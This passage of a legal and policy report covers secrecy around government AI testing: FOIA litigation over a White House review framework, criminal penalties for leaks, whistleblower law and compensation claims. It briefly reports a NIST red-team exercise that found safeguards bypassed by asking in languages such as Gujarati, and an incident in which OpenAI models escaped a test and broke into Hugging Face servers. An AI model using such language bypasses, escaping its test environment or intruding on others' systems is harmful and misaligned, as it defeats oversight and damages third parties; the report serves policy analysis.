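FOIA's exemptions let agencies withhold information from the public, but they give no authority to withhold it from Congress. A committee can therefore ask CAISI for Alder's whole file and subpoena it if the agency refuses. Agencies generally treat a letter from a single member without a committee's backing like anyone else's request.

A reporter cannot use FOIA to get a committee's copy of the file, because U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2025) excludes Congress from its definition of an agency. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could read Alder's forecast aloud on the Senate floor and risk only angering colleagues.

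Courts can also order the government or the company to produce such documents in a lawsuit, for example if a hospital sued Alder over a cyberattack its model carried out. FOIA's exemptions do not determine what a party must hand over in court. Even if the judge sealed the filings, a secret that became important evidence might be hard to keep out of a public trial.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

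Critics of the current arrangements worry less about leaks than about excessive secrecy. The main court case concerns the White House's unpublished testing framework.

Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies on August 7, 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on September 1, asks for the framework's text, the companies taking part, the legal authority and the terms of participation. It expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Protect Democracy argues that the government is deciding which models may be released, when, and to whom, under rules that neither Congress nor the public has seen. It also argues that the request is urgent because new models keep going through the process before anybody can examine it.

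The first response came quickly. By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus saw. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, added the dry subtitle "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied for all four agencies that it was withholding everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

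- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cites Exemptions 1 and 3, and Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and other privileged material.
- A draft executive order from May is the only record the government offers on its legal authority. It relies on Exemption 5 for this one.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The government cites Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, and explains that it derived the names from confidential customer lists.

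The claim about the customer lists is fairly strong, because companies normally keep such lists private and a message that repeats the names would reveal them even though an official wrote it. Withholding the draft order is also conventional, because officials and lawyers need to discuss a policy before the president adopts it.

The government's case for withholding the framework looks weaker. A White House official called it unclassified in August, and The Next Web reported at the time that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Yet the October letter warned of "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may quote a classified threshold. If it quotes a threshold, they should be able to black that out and release the rest, but the letter says no part can be separated for release.

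Exemption 3 raises a similar doubt. The government relies on a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information and defensive measures that companies share with it. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, that law cites the right paragraph. But it may not cover a set of rules that officials wrote for companies, because such rules don't much resemble threat information that a company reports.

Exemption 5 normally covers advice that comes before a decision, but the framework is apparently final, and the White House has shown it to companies with their own interests at stake. The government also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim of privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which the government had distributed well beyond the president's advisers. She objected to governing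 by "secret law". That ruling does not bind other judges, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the AI records by early November.

Publishing the seven pages would probably do the companies very little harm. They contain the government's own rules, which a company needs to know to judge whether its secrets would be safe. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this gives the large laboratories an advantage. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for publication.

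### Test results that never came out

The public might learn more about actual dangers from test results than from the framework, which contains rules. Administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports in June, and FOIA could not make it resume them. FOIA does apply to the reports CAISI has already written, though the agency could call an unfinished one a draft and claim Exemption 5 to withhold it.

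The government had held back red-teaming results before. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise that NIST organized with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, Meta's Llama model would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu.

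NIST finished the report but never published it. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED*, as relayed by The Decoder, that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the only accounts of the motive are anonymous.

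If those accounts are right, trade secrets had nothing to do with it. Anyone could already download Llama's weights, and the companies had sent representatives to the exercise. There was a reasonable case for withholding the exact prompts until the companies had fixed the flaws, but it did not extend to the finding that safeguards work worse in Gujarati, which people who run chatbots in India could have used immediately. The participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to be useful, which might have embarrassed the agency more than any company.

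### Redactions under state law

State laws require the companies themselves to publish, and let them decide what to redact. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. A developer may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The law has no procedure for the state to contest a redaction.

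New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hattingh studied the September 2025 drafts of the New York and California laws, along with bills in Michigan and Illinois. New York's draft let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted plan, while California's did not. But the New York draft did not require officials to ask, and it set no rules for what they could do with the full text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the draft may not reflect the final rules.

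Hattingh's larger objection is that a company could follow such a law perfectly and still hide something important, since it may redact a dangerous ability that is also a real trade secret. He proposes that companies lose the right to redact a trade secret when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk. He also wants the attorney general to review redactions, after giving the company a chance to suggest another way to convey the point. There are precedents in federal law on hazardous chemicals, which lets members of the public petition for a challenge to a secrecy claim, and in California law, which already denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data.

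Hattingh's public-interest exception would help against a company that uses commercial secrecy as an excuse to withhold information, but it would still let a company redact on safety grounds. It would therefore help less in a case like METR's study of Anthropic. Anthropic said the redacted evidence could speed up its rivals, which is a commercial reason but arguably also a safety one. The review procedure would matter more there, because somebody outside the company would have to agree that the danger was real. The FRONTIER Act's procedure for challenging redactions does not cover the documents a company writes itself.

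### What the companies reply

The companies can argue that a public document reaches everyone, including foreign laboratories and criminals. Officials can instead share a jailbreak only with the engineers who need to fix it. Anthropic makes much the same point about research methods in explaining its redactions.

They also offer outside review as a substitute for publication. A senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan that would require companies to submit their technology to third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In such reviews, the reviewers read the confidential evidence and the public gets their conclusions. This protects secrets well, but the public must trust reviewers whose evidence it cannot check. It also works only if the company cannot edit the conclusions.

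Companies sometimes publish a lot without a legal order. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page account of what went wrong, including why its safeguards failed. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, released their own analysis the same day, based on roughly 1,300 transcripts that showed about 700 AI agents taking part in the attack.

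Protect Democracy cites this in its complaint as proof that detailed disclosure can be quick, and contrasts it with the government's silence about its own tests. The example also helps the companies' case, since OpenAI let outsiders see the transcripts. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in quiet, because Hugging Face knew about it and could have disclosed it. A company has much less reason to publish a worrying result from an internal test, because there is no outside victim.

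One compromise would be to borrow the Vaughn index from FOIA. A company or agency that withheld test evidence would list each item, describe it in general terms and give a separate reason for withholding it. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss was close to this. Such a list can itself reveal sensitive information, but a judge in a FOIA case can read the sensitive entries in private, and an attorney general could do the same.

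## What punishment do officials and contractors face for leaking?

A federal employee who leaks a company's secrets can go to prison for up to a year under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). That law probably doesn't cover a contractor's employee who leaks the same secrets. Statutes with heavier penalties apply to both, but most require prosecutors to prove that the leaker meant to benefit someone or that the secret concerned national defense.

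### Who and what the Trade Secrets Act covers

Section 1905 of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, applies to officers and employees of the United States and its agencies. Congress later added three small groups: agents in certain antitrust investigations (1980), people acting for a housing finance regulator (1992), and private-sector employees on loan to an agency under one exchange program (2002). Congress would hardly have needed to add them if "employee" already included everyone who works for the government under contract. The federal bribery statute, by comparison, covers anyone "acting for or on behalf of" the United States, and in 1984 the Supreme Court applied it to managers of a private non-profit that administered federal housing grants. No published decision appears to apply section 1905 that broadly. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government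 Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, lists federal employment as the first thing they must prove.

Some nondisclosure forms for contractors cite section 1905 anyway. Signing one helps show that the person knew the material was secret, but the form cannot extend the statute to people it doesn't already cover. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act treats scientists on temporary loan from universities as federal employees for the purposes of section 1905, so a loaned scientist and a contractor could face different criminal penalties for leaking the same memo.

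On a plain reading, the section also does not cover former employees. It punishes someone who discloses a secret while "being an officer or employee", which would exclude a tester who leaves CAISI, joins a rival laboratory and describes a training method there. Only the clause on the exchange program includes people who "were" assigned to an agency.

The range of information is much wider, covering anything that "concerns or relates to" a firm's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, along with its finances. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), Judge Garwood rejected a literal reading of the section, which would make it a crime for an official to mention almost anything about a company. The court limited the section to confidential information, meaning information that a statute, a regulation or official agency policy forbids employees to release. The employee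 must also know that the disclosure is forbidden. The court upheld the conviction of Wallace Wallington, a Customs Service employee who had searched a law-enforcement database for a friend who suspected several people of drug dealing, and had told her what he found.

Under that test, an AI testing office protects companies better if it has written rules about what is confidential. If its policy covers documents but not what engineers mention in interviews, a tester who repeats an engineer's remark has a good defense. The test also helps protect jailbreaks that the government's own testers discover, which trade secret law and FOIA's exemptions cover poorly. A working jailbreak relates to a company's "operations", so an employee who privately passed one on against agency policy would probably violate section 1905.

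### What "not authorized by law" means

A disclosure is legal if a statute or a regulation with the force of law authorizes it. The Supreme Court's *Chrysler* decision requires the regulation to be a substantive rule, not an internal procedure. A manager's informal permission is therefore weak protection, though an employee who relied on it could argue they did not know the disclosure was forbidden.

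Employees can break the law by disclosing information to another government employee. Dellinger, Keeney and Watson defended one such conviction in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Salome Palomo, an immigration inspector, knew of an investigation into a customs inspector suspected of helping drug smugglers. She told a colleague who was romantically involved with the suspect, and the colleague warned him the same evening. Palomo argued that section 1905 does not apply to disclosures between government employees. The government replied that the section allows an agency to use information internally, but that this colleague had no part in the investigation.

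By the same reasoning, a CAISI tester may discuss a model's weaknesses with others on the test but not with a friend in another office. It is less clear whether the tester may share them with the NSA, because the cases in the brief concern use inside one agency. A written agreement naming every agency involved in a test would protect both the testers and the company.

### How often anyone goes to prison

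The maximum punishment is one year in prison and a fine. Under general sentencing law, the fine can reach $100,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. A convicted employee must also lose their job.

Actual sentences have been much lighter. Wallington paid $250 and served two years of probation. Palomo got two years of probation, including six months of home confinement. Garwood called convictions "very rare" and knew of only one other reported opinion involving one. Prosecutions still seem uncommon. Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse listed two in fiscal 2026 as of August. It is unclear from the count whether either case involved a company's secrets.

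There may be few cases because officials rarely leak. The low penalty is probably also a reason, since a prosecutor with limited time has little reason to spend months on a misdemeanor. The manual discourages charges under section 1905 when an official released information in a good-faith attempt to comply with FOIA.

### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

Two statutes on stolen trade secrets apply to everyone, including contractors and former officials. Section 1832 of title 18 carries up to 10 years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the thief must know that taking the secret will injure its owner and benefit someone else. Under the statute, that benefit must be economic. Section 1831 carries up to 15 years and requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities,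 but the benefit need not be economic.

Lawful access is no defense to either charge. A tester who is allowed to read a training recipe still commits theft by copying or sending it without authorization, with the required intent. Section 1832 also covers secrets related to products and services that a company uses itself. Congress added these in 2012, after an appeals court threw out the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who had taken code for the bank's internal trading system. Laboratories' internal research tools should now qualify.

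Some leakers clearly meet the intent requirements. A tester who sells a method to a rival laboratory plainly violates section 1832. If the rival is Chinese, prosecutors may also bring charges under section 1831, as they did successfully against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but they would have to connect the buyer to the state. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a foreign instrumentality is an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, and a private laboratory may not meet that description.

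A tester who gives documents to a newspaper because they think a company is hiding a danger is much harder to convict under either section. The tester may know that publication will hurt the company, but prosecutors would have to prove that the tester intended someone else to profit from the secret. Section 1905 has no such requirement and would fit better, provided the tester is a federal employee.

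Neither theft statute restricts the government's ordinary work. The law firm KKC's guide, *18 U.S.C. § 1833*, explains that the statutes exempt lawful activity by government agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction with other laws*, they also do not affect lawful FOIA releases. Neither exception would protect an official who secretly copied a file for a competitor.

### Computer fraud and government property

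The Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors can often also charge a trade secret thief with computer fraud or wire fraud. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The basic offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for private gain or the information was worth more than $5,000.

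The Supreme Court narrowed this law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. His job allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Van Buren's conduct closely resembles Wallington's, but Wallington was a federal employee and section 1905 applied to him.

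After *Van Buren*, a contractor who copies a company's risk analysis from a folder they are allowed to open has probably not committed computer fraud, whatever their reason. Using a colleague's password to get into a folder they are locked out of probably is computer fraud. An agency that gives every tester access to every file therefore makes theft easier and gives up one of the few charges that could apply to a contractor. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can put a folder off limits or only a technical barrier can.

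The prosecutors' manual also mentions section 641 of title 18, which punishes theft of a "thing of value of the United States" with up to ten years in prison. The section may not help much against leaks of a company's secrets, because those belong to the company. Even an agency's own secrets may not qualify. In 2022, in a case about hedge funds that had traded on a health agency's unannounced plans for payment rates, the federal appeals court in New York held that the plans were not a thing of value under this section. The same reasoning could protect someone who leaked officials' plans to delay a model.

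### The Espionage Act

If a test involves national defense information, leakers face much more serious charges. Under section 793 of title 18, part of the Espionage Act, anyone who willfully gives such information to a person not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the leaker wanted to harm the country, but for information passed on from memory, they must show that the leaker had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 794, which covers delivering defense information to foreign governments, allows life imprisonment and, in some cases, the death penalty.

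If a model invented a working attack on a power grid during an NSA test, the attack would probably count as defense information, but a company's data-filtering method probably would not, even if it were in the same report. Because the benchmarks under the June 2026 order are classified, criminal law protects the government's test material much more strongly than most of the information the company provides.

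### Why a careless upload may not be a crime

An official who pastes a company's unclassified risk analysis into an ordinary chatbot account does not violate the theft statutes, because the official does not intend to benefit anyone at the company's expense. The computer fraud rules do not apply either, because the official was allowed to open the file.

Guilt is less clear under section 1905. An official who had read a policy against using outside chatbots and ignored it might be guilty, since the section covers making information known "in any manner". An official who believed the agency had approved the tool would lack the knowledge that *Wallington* requires. Most cases would probably fall between these, with an official who knew the analysis was confidential but did not think that entering it into a chatbot counted as disclosing it. A prosecutor might well decline to charge that official.

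Under section 793(f) of the Espionage Act, people who let defense information leave its proper place through gross negligence face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have hardly ever used this provision, and it would not cover the risk analysis unless the contents concerned national defense.

The remaining punishment is workplace discipline, which does not require a criminal state of mind. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sanctions for improper actions by Customs officers* makes improper disclosure of an importer's business information a ground for suspension or dismissal, with possible prosecution if the officer was paid for it. An agency can also remove a contractor's employee from a project or cancel the contract.

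### Laws written for one kind of record

Congress has written stricter or clearer rules for several kinds of information. The table compares them with section 1905. Fines for individuals can generally reach $100,000 for offenses with a one-year maximum prison sentence and $250,000 for those with a five-year maximum.

| Information | Are contractors' staff covered? | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
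|---|---|---|---|
| Business secrets in general (section 1905) | Not ordinarily | Knows disclosure is forbidden, under *Wallington* | 1 year, plus loss of office |
| Toxic-substance data | Yes, any individual with access under the law | Knows it is protected and willfully discloses it | 1 year |
| Pesticide data | Yes, the law treats them as federal employees | Knows disclosure is prohibited and acts willfully | 1 year |
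| Tax returns | Yes, contractors in tax administration and their staff | Willful | 5 years; federal employees also lose their jobs |
| Federal statistics (the CIPSEA law) | Yes, if they are agents who have sworn to keep the rules | Knows disclosure is prohibited and acts willfully | 5 years |
| Critical-infrastructure information | Not named | Knowing | 1 year, plus loss of office |

A judge could give Charles Littlejohn, a contractor's employee, a substantial sentence because the law allows up to five years in prison for leaking tax returns. If he had leaked trade secrets from an AI test to the same newspapers, section 1905 would not have covered him.

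None of these laws currently fits AI testing. CIPSEA protects information that an agency collects only for statistics under a promise of confidentiality, but officials use AI tests to make decisions about particular companies. The critical-infrastructure law might protect some reports of software flaws that a company voluntarily sends to CISA, but it has the same gap for contractors as section 1905.

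The toxic-substances law would be the best model for deciding whom an AI statute covers. It applies to any individual who obtains protected information under the law and knowingly discloses it, so a similar clause could cover subcontractors, staff of state attorneys general and people who have since changed jobs. The pesticide law would be simpler to copy because it covers contractors and their employees in one sentence, and it also covers former federal employees. A clause based on either law would also need to define protected information to include the government's own findings about a company's safeguards.

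Current proposals do little to punish individuals who leak. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would take away an independent verification organization's license if it failed to meet its obligations, which could include confidentiality. That might deter the organization, but an employee who had already resigned would have little to lose. The earlier Great American AI Act draft required a certification from contractors and temporary fellows, but it was unrelated to secrecy. Before doing AI work for an agency, they had to certify that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions", according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

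The Defense Department fills part of the gap by contract. Under 10 U.S.C. 3775 (reprinted by CustomsMobile), a support contractor with access to another company's technical data must not be affiliated with that company's direct competitors and must agree to use the data only for the purposes in its contract. CAISI could require the same without new legislation, although breaking a contract is not in itself a crime.

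### Whom a tester can warn

Section 1833(b) of title 18 gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret laws when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings under seal. It extends to contractors and consultants, according to the official text from govinfo. An employer that fails to tell its workers about the immunity cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from them.

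This immunity would not cover a tester who went to a newspaper. It may not cover every warning about danger either, because building a model that can help design a virus is not necessarily illegal. State laws such as California's have reduced this problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents, so a tester who finds that a company has hidden one has a violation to report.

Federal employees have broader protection against retaliation. The main whistleblower law covers disclosures that an employee reasonably believes show lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It does not protect a public disclosure that a statute specifically prohibits, and section 1905 may be such a statute. An employee can avoid that problem by reporting to the agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal office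 that handles whistleblower complaints. The law bars an agency from firing someone for a protected disclosure, but it does not expressly grant immunity from prosecution.

In *Wallington*, Garwood accepted that an employee's right to speak on "a matter of vital public concern" might outweigh secrecy in an extraordinary case. A tester who revealed that a company was about to release a model that could cause mass deaths might have a strong argument, but relying on it would be unwise because the court did not say how it would decide such a case.

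A similar law covers contractors at ordinary agencies, but it protects only reports to recipients such as Congress, inspectors general and responsible officials. An older version of the implementing rule, *Scope of section* in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes work for the intelligence agencies. *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, part of the federal purchasing rules, restricts confidentiality agreements that would stop a contractor's workers from reporting waste or fraud, but it does not cover agreements that workers sign at a federal agency's request. A separate law requires agencies to include whistleblower rights in their own agreements.

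NSA employees and contractors use a separate system for whistleblowing, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2018) describes as reporting wrongdoing "in a lawful manner to those who can correct" it. In practice, that means reporting to supervisors, inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees. A tester who finds something alarming in a classified model test cannot lawfully send the details to CAISI's public mailbox or to an academic who could check them.

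The Great American AI Act draft would have protected AI companies' employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, with remedies of reinstatement and double back pay. The FRONTIER Act's July text has no such protection. Its absence also affects government testers, because they often learn where to look from someone inside the company.

### Would harsher penalties stop leaks?

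A longer sentence might deter more leaks. A training method could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a competitor, and a year in prison is a small deterrent to someone offered even one percent of that. Making leaks a felony would also give prosecutors more reason to investigate. Garwood argued that people who fear uncontrolled disclosure of their trade secrets will be less willing to give them to the government. This matters especially for voluntary testing, where a tougher law might persuade a company to allow a deeper test even if it stopped few leaks.

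Research on crime in general is less encouraging. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence does. If a leaker thinks there is a 2% chance of going to prison, raising the sentence from one year to five raises the expected time in prison from about one week to five. Keeping the sentence at one year but raising the chance of prison to 20% raises the expected time to more than ten weeks, and Nagin's findings suggest that this change would deter people more.

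Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, and there seems to be no good study of people who leak business secrets from government offices. Testers are educated people with careers to lose, so they might pay more attention to a statute than a burglar does. But Littlejohn spent months planning how to avoid the IRS's alarms despite a possible five-year sentence, and Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents to an online chat group despite the Espionage Act. Heavy penalties clearly do not stop everyone, but it is impossible to tell from these cases how many people they did stop, because those people never appear in court records.

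Harsher penalties might also make it harder to hire testers, who can earn far more at the companies they test. The Great American AI Act draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, which suggests that its sponsors saw recruitment as a problem. But a law that punishes only knowing, willful leaks should not deter many honest applicants. The Census Bureau hired hundreds of thousands of temporary workers for the 2020 count even though they faced up to five years in prison for disclosing people's answers. The comparison is imperfect because few of those workers were turning down much higher pay at an AI company. A penalty for carelessness would be more likely to deter applicants, because a scientist handling hundreds of files could reasonably worry about making one mistake.

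A more serious worry is that a new penalty could deter warnings. Since *Palomo*, even telling the wrong federal colleague can be a crime, and a tester facing five years in prison might not tell a biologist at another agency about a dangerous result. OpenAI's October dispute with three of its researchers shows how easily two sides can disagree about whether sharing was part of the job. A law that creates a new penalty should therefore list people whom testers may always tell, including cleared experts at other agencies, and protect testers who report dangers that no law yet forbids.

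On this evidence, extending the existing one-year penalty to contractors and former employees would probably do more good than raising it to five years for the federal employees it already covers. The extension would close a known gap without making honest testers more afraid to report a danger.

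## Can a company recover its losses from the government?

A company can sometimes recover its losses, but only if its claim fits one of a few narrow categories. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has consented to that kind of suit, which it has done mainly through two statutes. The Tucker Act allows claims based on the Constitution or on a contract with the government, and the larger ones go to the Court of Federal Claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence) that federal employees commit in the course of their work. A company whose secrets leaked from an AI test would have to argue that the government took its property, committed a tort or broke a contract, and it has the best chance if it holds a signed, binding contract.

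### A taking of property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the EPA could use such data to judge competitors' applications and could disclose much of it to the public. Monsanto's right to compensation depended on the protections the law gave when the company submitted each set of data.

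| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless the company received just compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | The new rules, which warned companies about use and disclosure | No, if the EPA followed those rules |

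Monsanto argued that the Trade Secrets Act had protected its earliest data, but the Court held that a criminal law against unauthorized disclosure was not a promise to companies. Justice O'Connor disagreed on that point, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto Co*. Monsanto also could not get an order stopping the EPA, because it could claim money afterwards under the Tucker Act.

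S. 2938, the Energy Department bill, has no confidentiality clause, so a company that delivered its weights under it might be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. If Congress added a firm promise of secrecy, the company would have a stronger claim to compensation, and the government would risk owing more. Congress can instead avoid owing compensation by telling companies in advance how little confidentiality to expect, as the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) points out about drug applications.

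Many leaks would not be takings. The Congressional Research Service explains that a taking has to result from an act that is authorized or within an official's duties. Secretly selling a training method to a rival is neither authorized nor within a tester's duties.

The drug maker Vanda is testing in court whether the government owes compensation when officials reveal trade secrets while doing their jobs. Vanda says FDA reviewers disclosed details of two of its drugs when they told generic manufacturers how to fix their applications. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2024) called the question new and let the takings claim proceed, but ruled for the government a year later. The FDA had proposed the figures for how fast the drugs should dissolve, and Vanda had already published the other information in a patent application. Vanda's appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

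Something similar could easily happen in AI testing. Suppose a CAISI tester sees how one company blocks a jailbreak and suggests the same fix to another. If the first company invented the fix and the government had promised to keep it secret, the company might have a takings claim. If the tester invented it, the reasoning in *Vanda* suggests the company lost nothing it owned.

### Weights as a condition of deployment

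A law could require companies to hand over a model's weights before deploying it. The government would defend such a law by citing the Court's treatment of the data Monsanto submitted after 1978. By then, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data in return for a valuable registration.

In response, a company would cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. The First Circuit's *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* recounts that Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients by relative amount. The state could have published the lists. In 2002 the court blocked the law. It held that the state had offered no substantial benefit in return and could not make companies give up their secrets as a condition of selling a legal product, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002). But the three judges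 wrote separate opinions, as Holland & Knight (2004) point out, so the decision offers limited guidance to other courts.

The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the government could not make farmers surrender part of their raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A frontier model that can break into computer networks is surely closer to a pesticide than to a raisin. But pesticide makers already needed a registration, whereas no federal statute now requires a licence to release an AI model.

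Handing over weights would probably not be a taking by itself. Publishing a cigarette recipe destroys the secret, but a company that gives the Energy Department a copy of its weights still has a model that its competitors don't. The company would have a stronger claim if officials acting within their duties later disclosed weights that the law had promised to protect. A company would also have a better argument about models it trained before Congress passed the law, because it could not have taken the new terms into account.

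Elon Musk's company xAI is litigating a milder version of this dispute. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets, and xAI argues this takes its property. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Brittain's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI filed its opening brief on appeal in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

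Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much of value. He is less confident about the part of the law that reaches back to models released since 2022, because a company cannot undo those sales. He also thinks disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of the public interest. Government testing would therefore be easier to defend than publication, as long as the disclosures stayed confidential.

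### A tort claim

In August 2000 the FDA approved Unithroid, a thyroid drug made by Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company. The next day, the agency posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its website, including the order in which to combine the ingredients. The company noticed in December, and the last of the information stayed online until January 23, 2001. The company sued for more than $1.3 billion.

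The trial judge dismissed the suit, attributing the losses to the FDA's decision to let competitors keep selling unapproved versions of the drug. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover such decisions, in which officials use their judgement on a question of policy. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit reinstated the claims over the disclosure in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005). Both sides appeared to agree that officials had no discretion to publish the secrets, because federal law forbade it. The Act also bars suits over certain deliberate wrongs, such as libel and interference with contracts, but it does not list misappropriation of trade secrets among them.

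The company still had to prove its losses, which could have been difficult because the FDA said it had checked the competitors' applications and found that none had used the information. There appears to be no published ruling on damages or announced settlement, so it is unclear whether the company received any money.

If CAISI accidentally posted an unredacted test report, the developer's case would look much like this one. Claims over other leaks would be harder to bring under the Act. It does not make the government liable for its independent contractors, which would be an immediate obstacle to a claim over a leak like Charles Littlejohn's. It covers employees only while they act within the scope of their jobs, which would usually exclude someone who sold a secret for personal profit. After a break-in, the government could argue that its spending on computer security was a policy decision.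 The company would then need to find a specific security rule that officials had broken.

A case can also fall outside the tort system if it depends on a contract. IPWatchdog describes how the boat builder United States Marine sued under the Act after the Navy gave the company's technical drawings to a rival. The courts eventually sent the case to the Court of Federal Claims because the Navy's duty of secrecy depended on a contract, even though the company had not signed it.

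### Breach of contract

Spectrum Sciences and Software won damages from the Air Force because it had a signed agreement. In 2000 the company was redesigning, at its own expense, a conveyor on which Air Force crews assemble bombs. The two sides signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a common arrangement for sharing research between a federal laboratory and a company. The agreement allowed the Air Force to show Spectrum's designs only to employees and contractors who needed them for the project and had agreed in writing to keep them confidential.

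Air Force officials then used the designs to write specifications for a new conveyor and sent those specifications to Spectrum's competitors. The engineer who drafted them had orders not to look at anything Spectrum had produced, but repeatedly did. Another company won the contract. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had repeatedly broken the agreement. Some of the breaches might have been innocent and others were deliberate, but the government was liable for them all.

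In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States* (2011), the judge awarded $1,211,754. He asked what a willing buyer would have paid for the designs at the time of the breach:

1. The Air Force then expected to buy 162 conveyors. At $128,206 each, that meant about $20.8 million in sales.
2. A profit margin of 15% would leave about $3.1 million.
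3. The judge deducted a charge for the equipment and other capital that the business would need.
4. He discounted the remaining profits by 17% a year, because a buyer would have had to wait for them and might never have received them.

The government's expert had put the loss at $477,008, partly by counting just the 71 units that the Air Force had ordered by 2008. The judge rejected that count because nobody could have known it in 2003. The award was hardly a windfall, since Spectrum had spent more than $1 million developing the designs and had to litigate for over six years.

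An AI company could bring a similar claim if its testing agreement is a binding contract, even if the government paid nothing. In 2010 the Court of Federal Claims accepted that it could award damages under a research agreement that involved no payment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010). But Anthropic's and OpenAI's memoranda of understanding with CAISI may state that they are not binding, and a judge would probably accept that. The official who signs must also have authority to bind the government. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States*, also in the Court of Federal Claims, the government denied that the people who had signed two confidentiality agreements had that authority.

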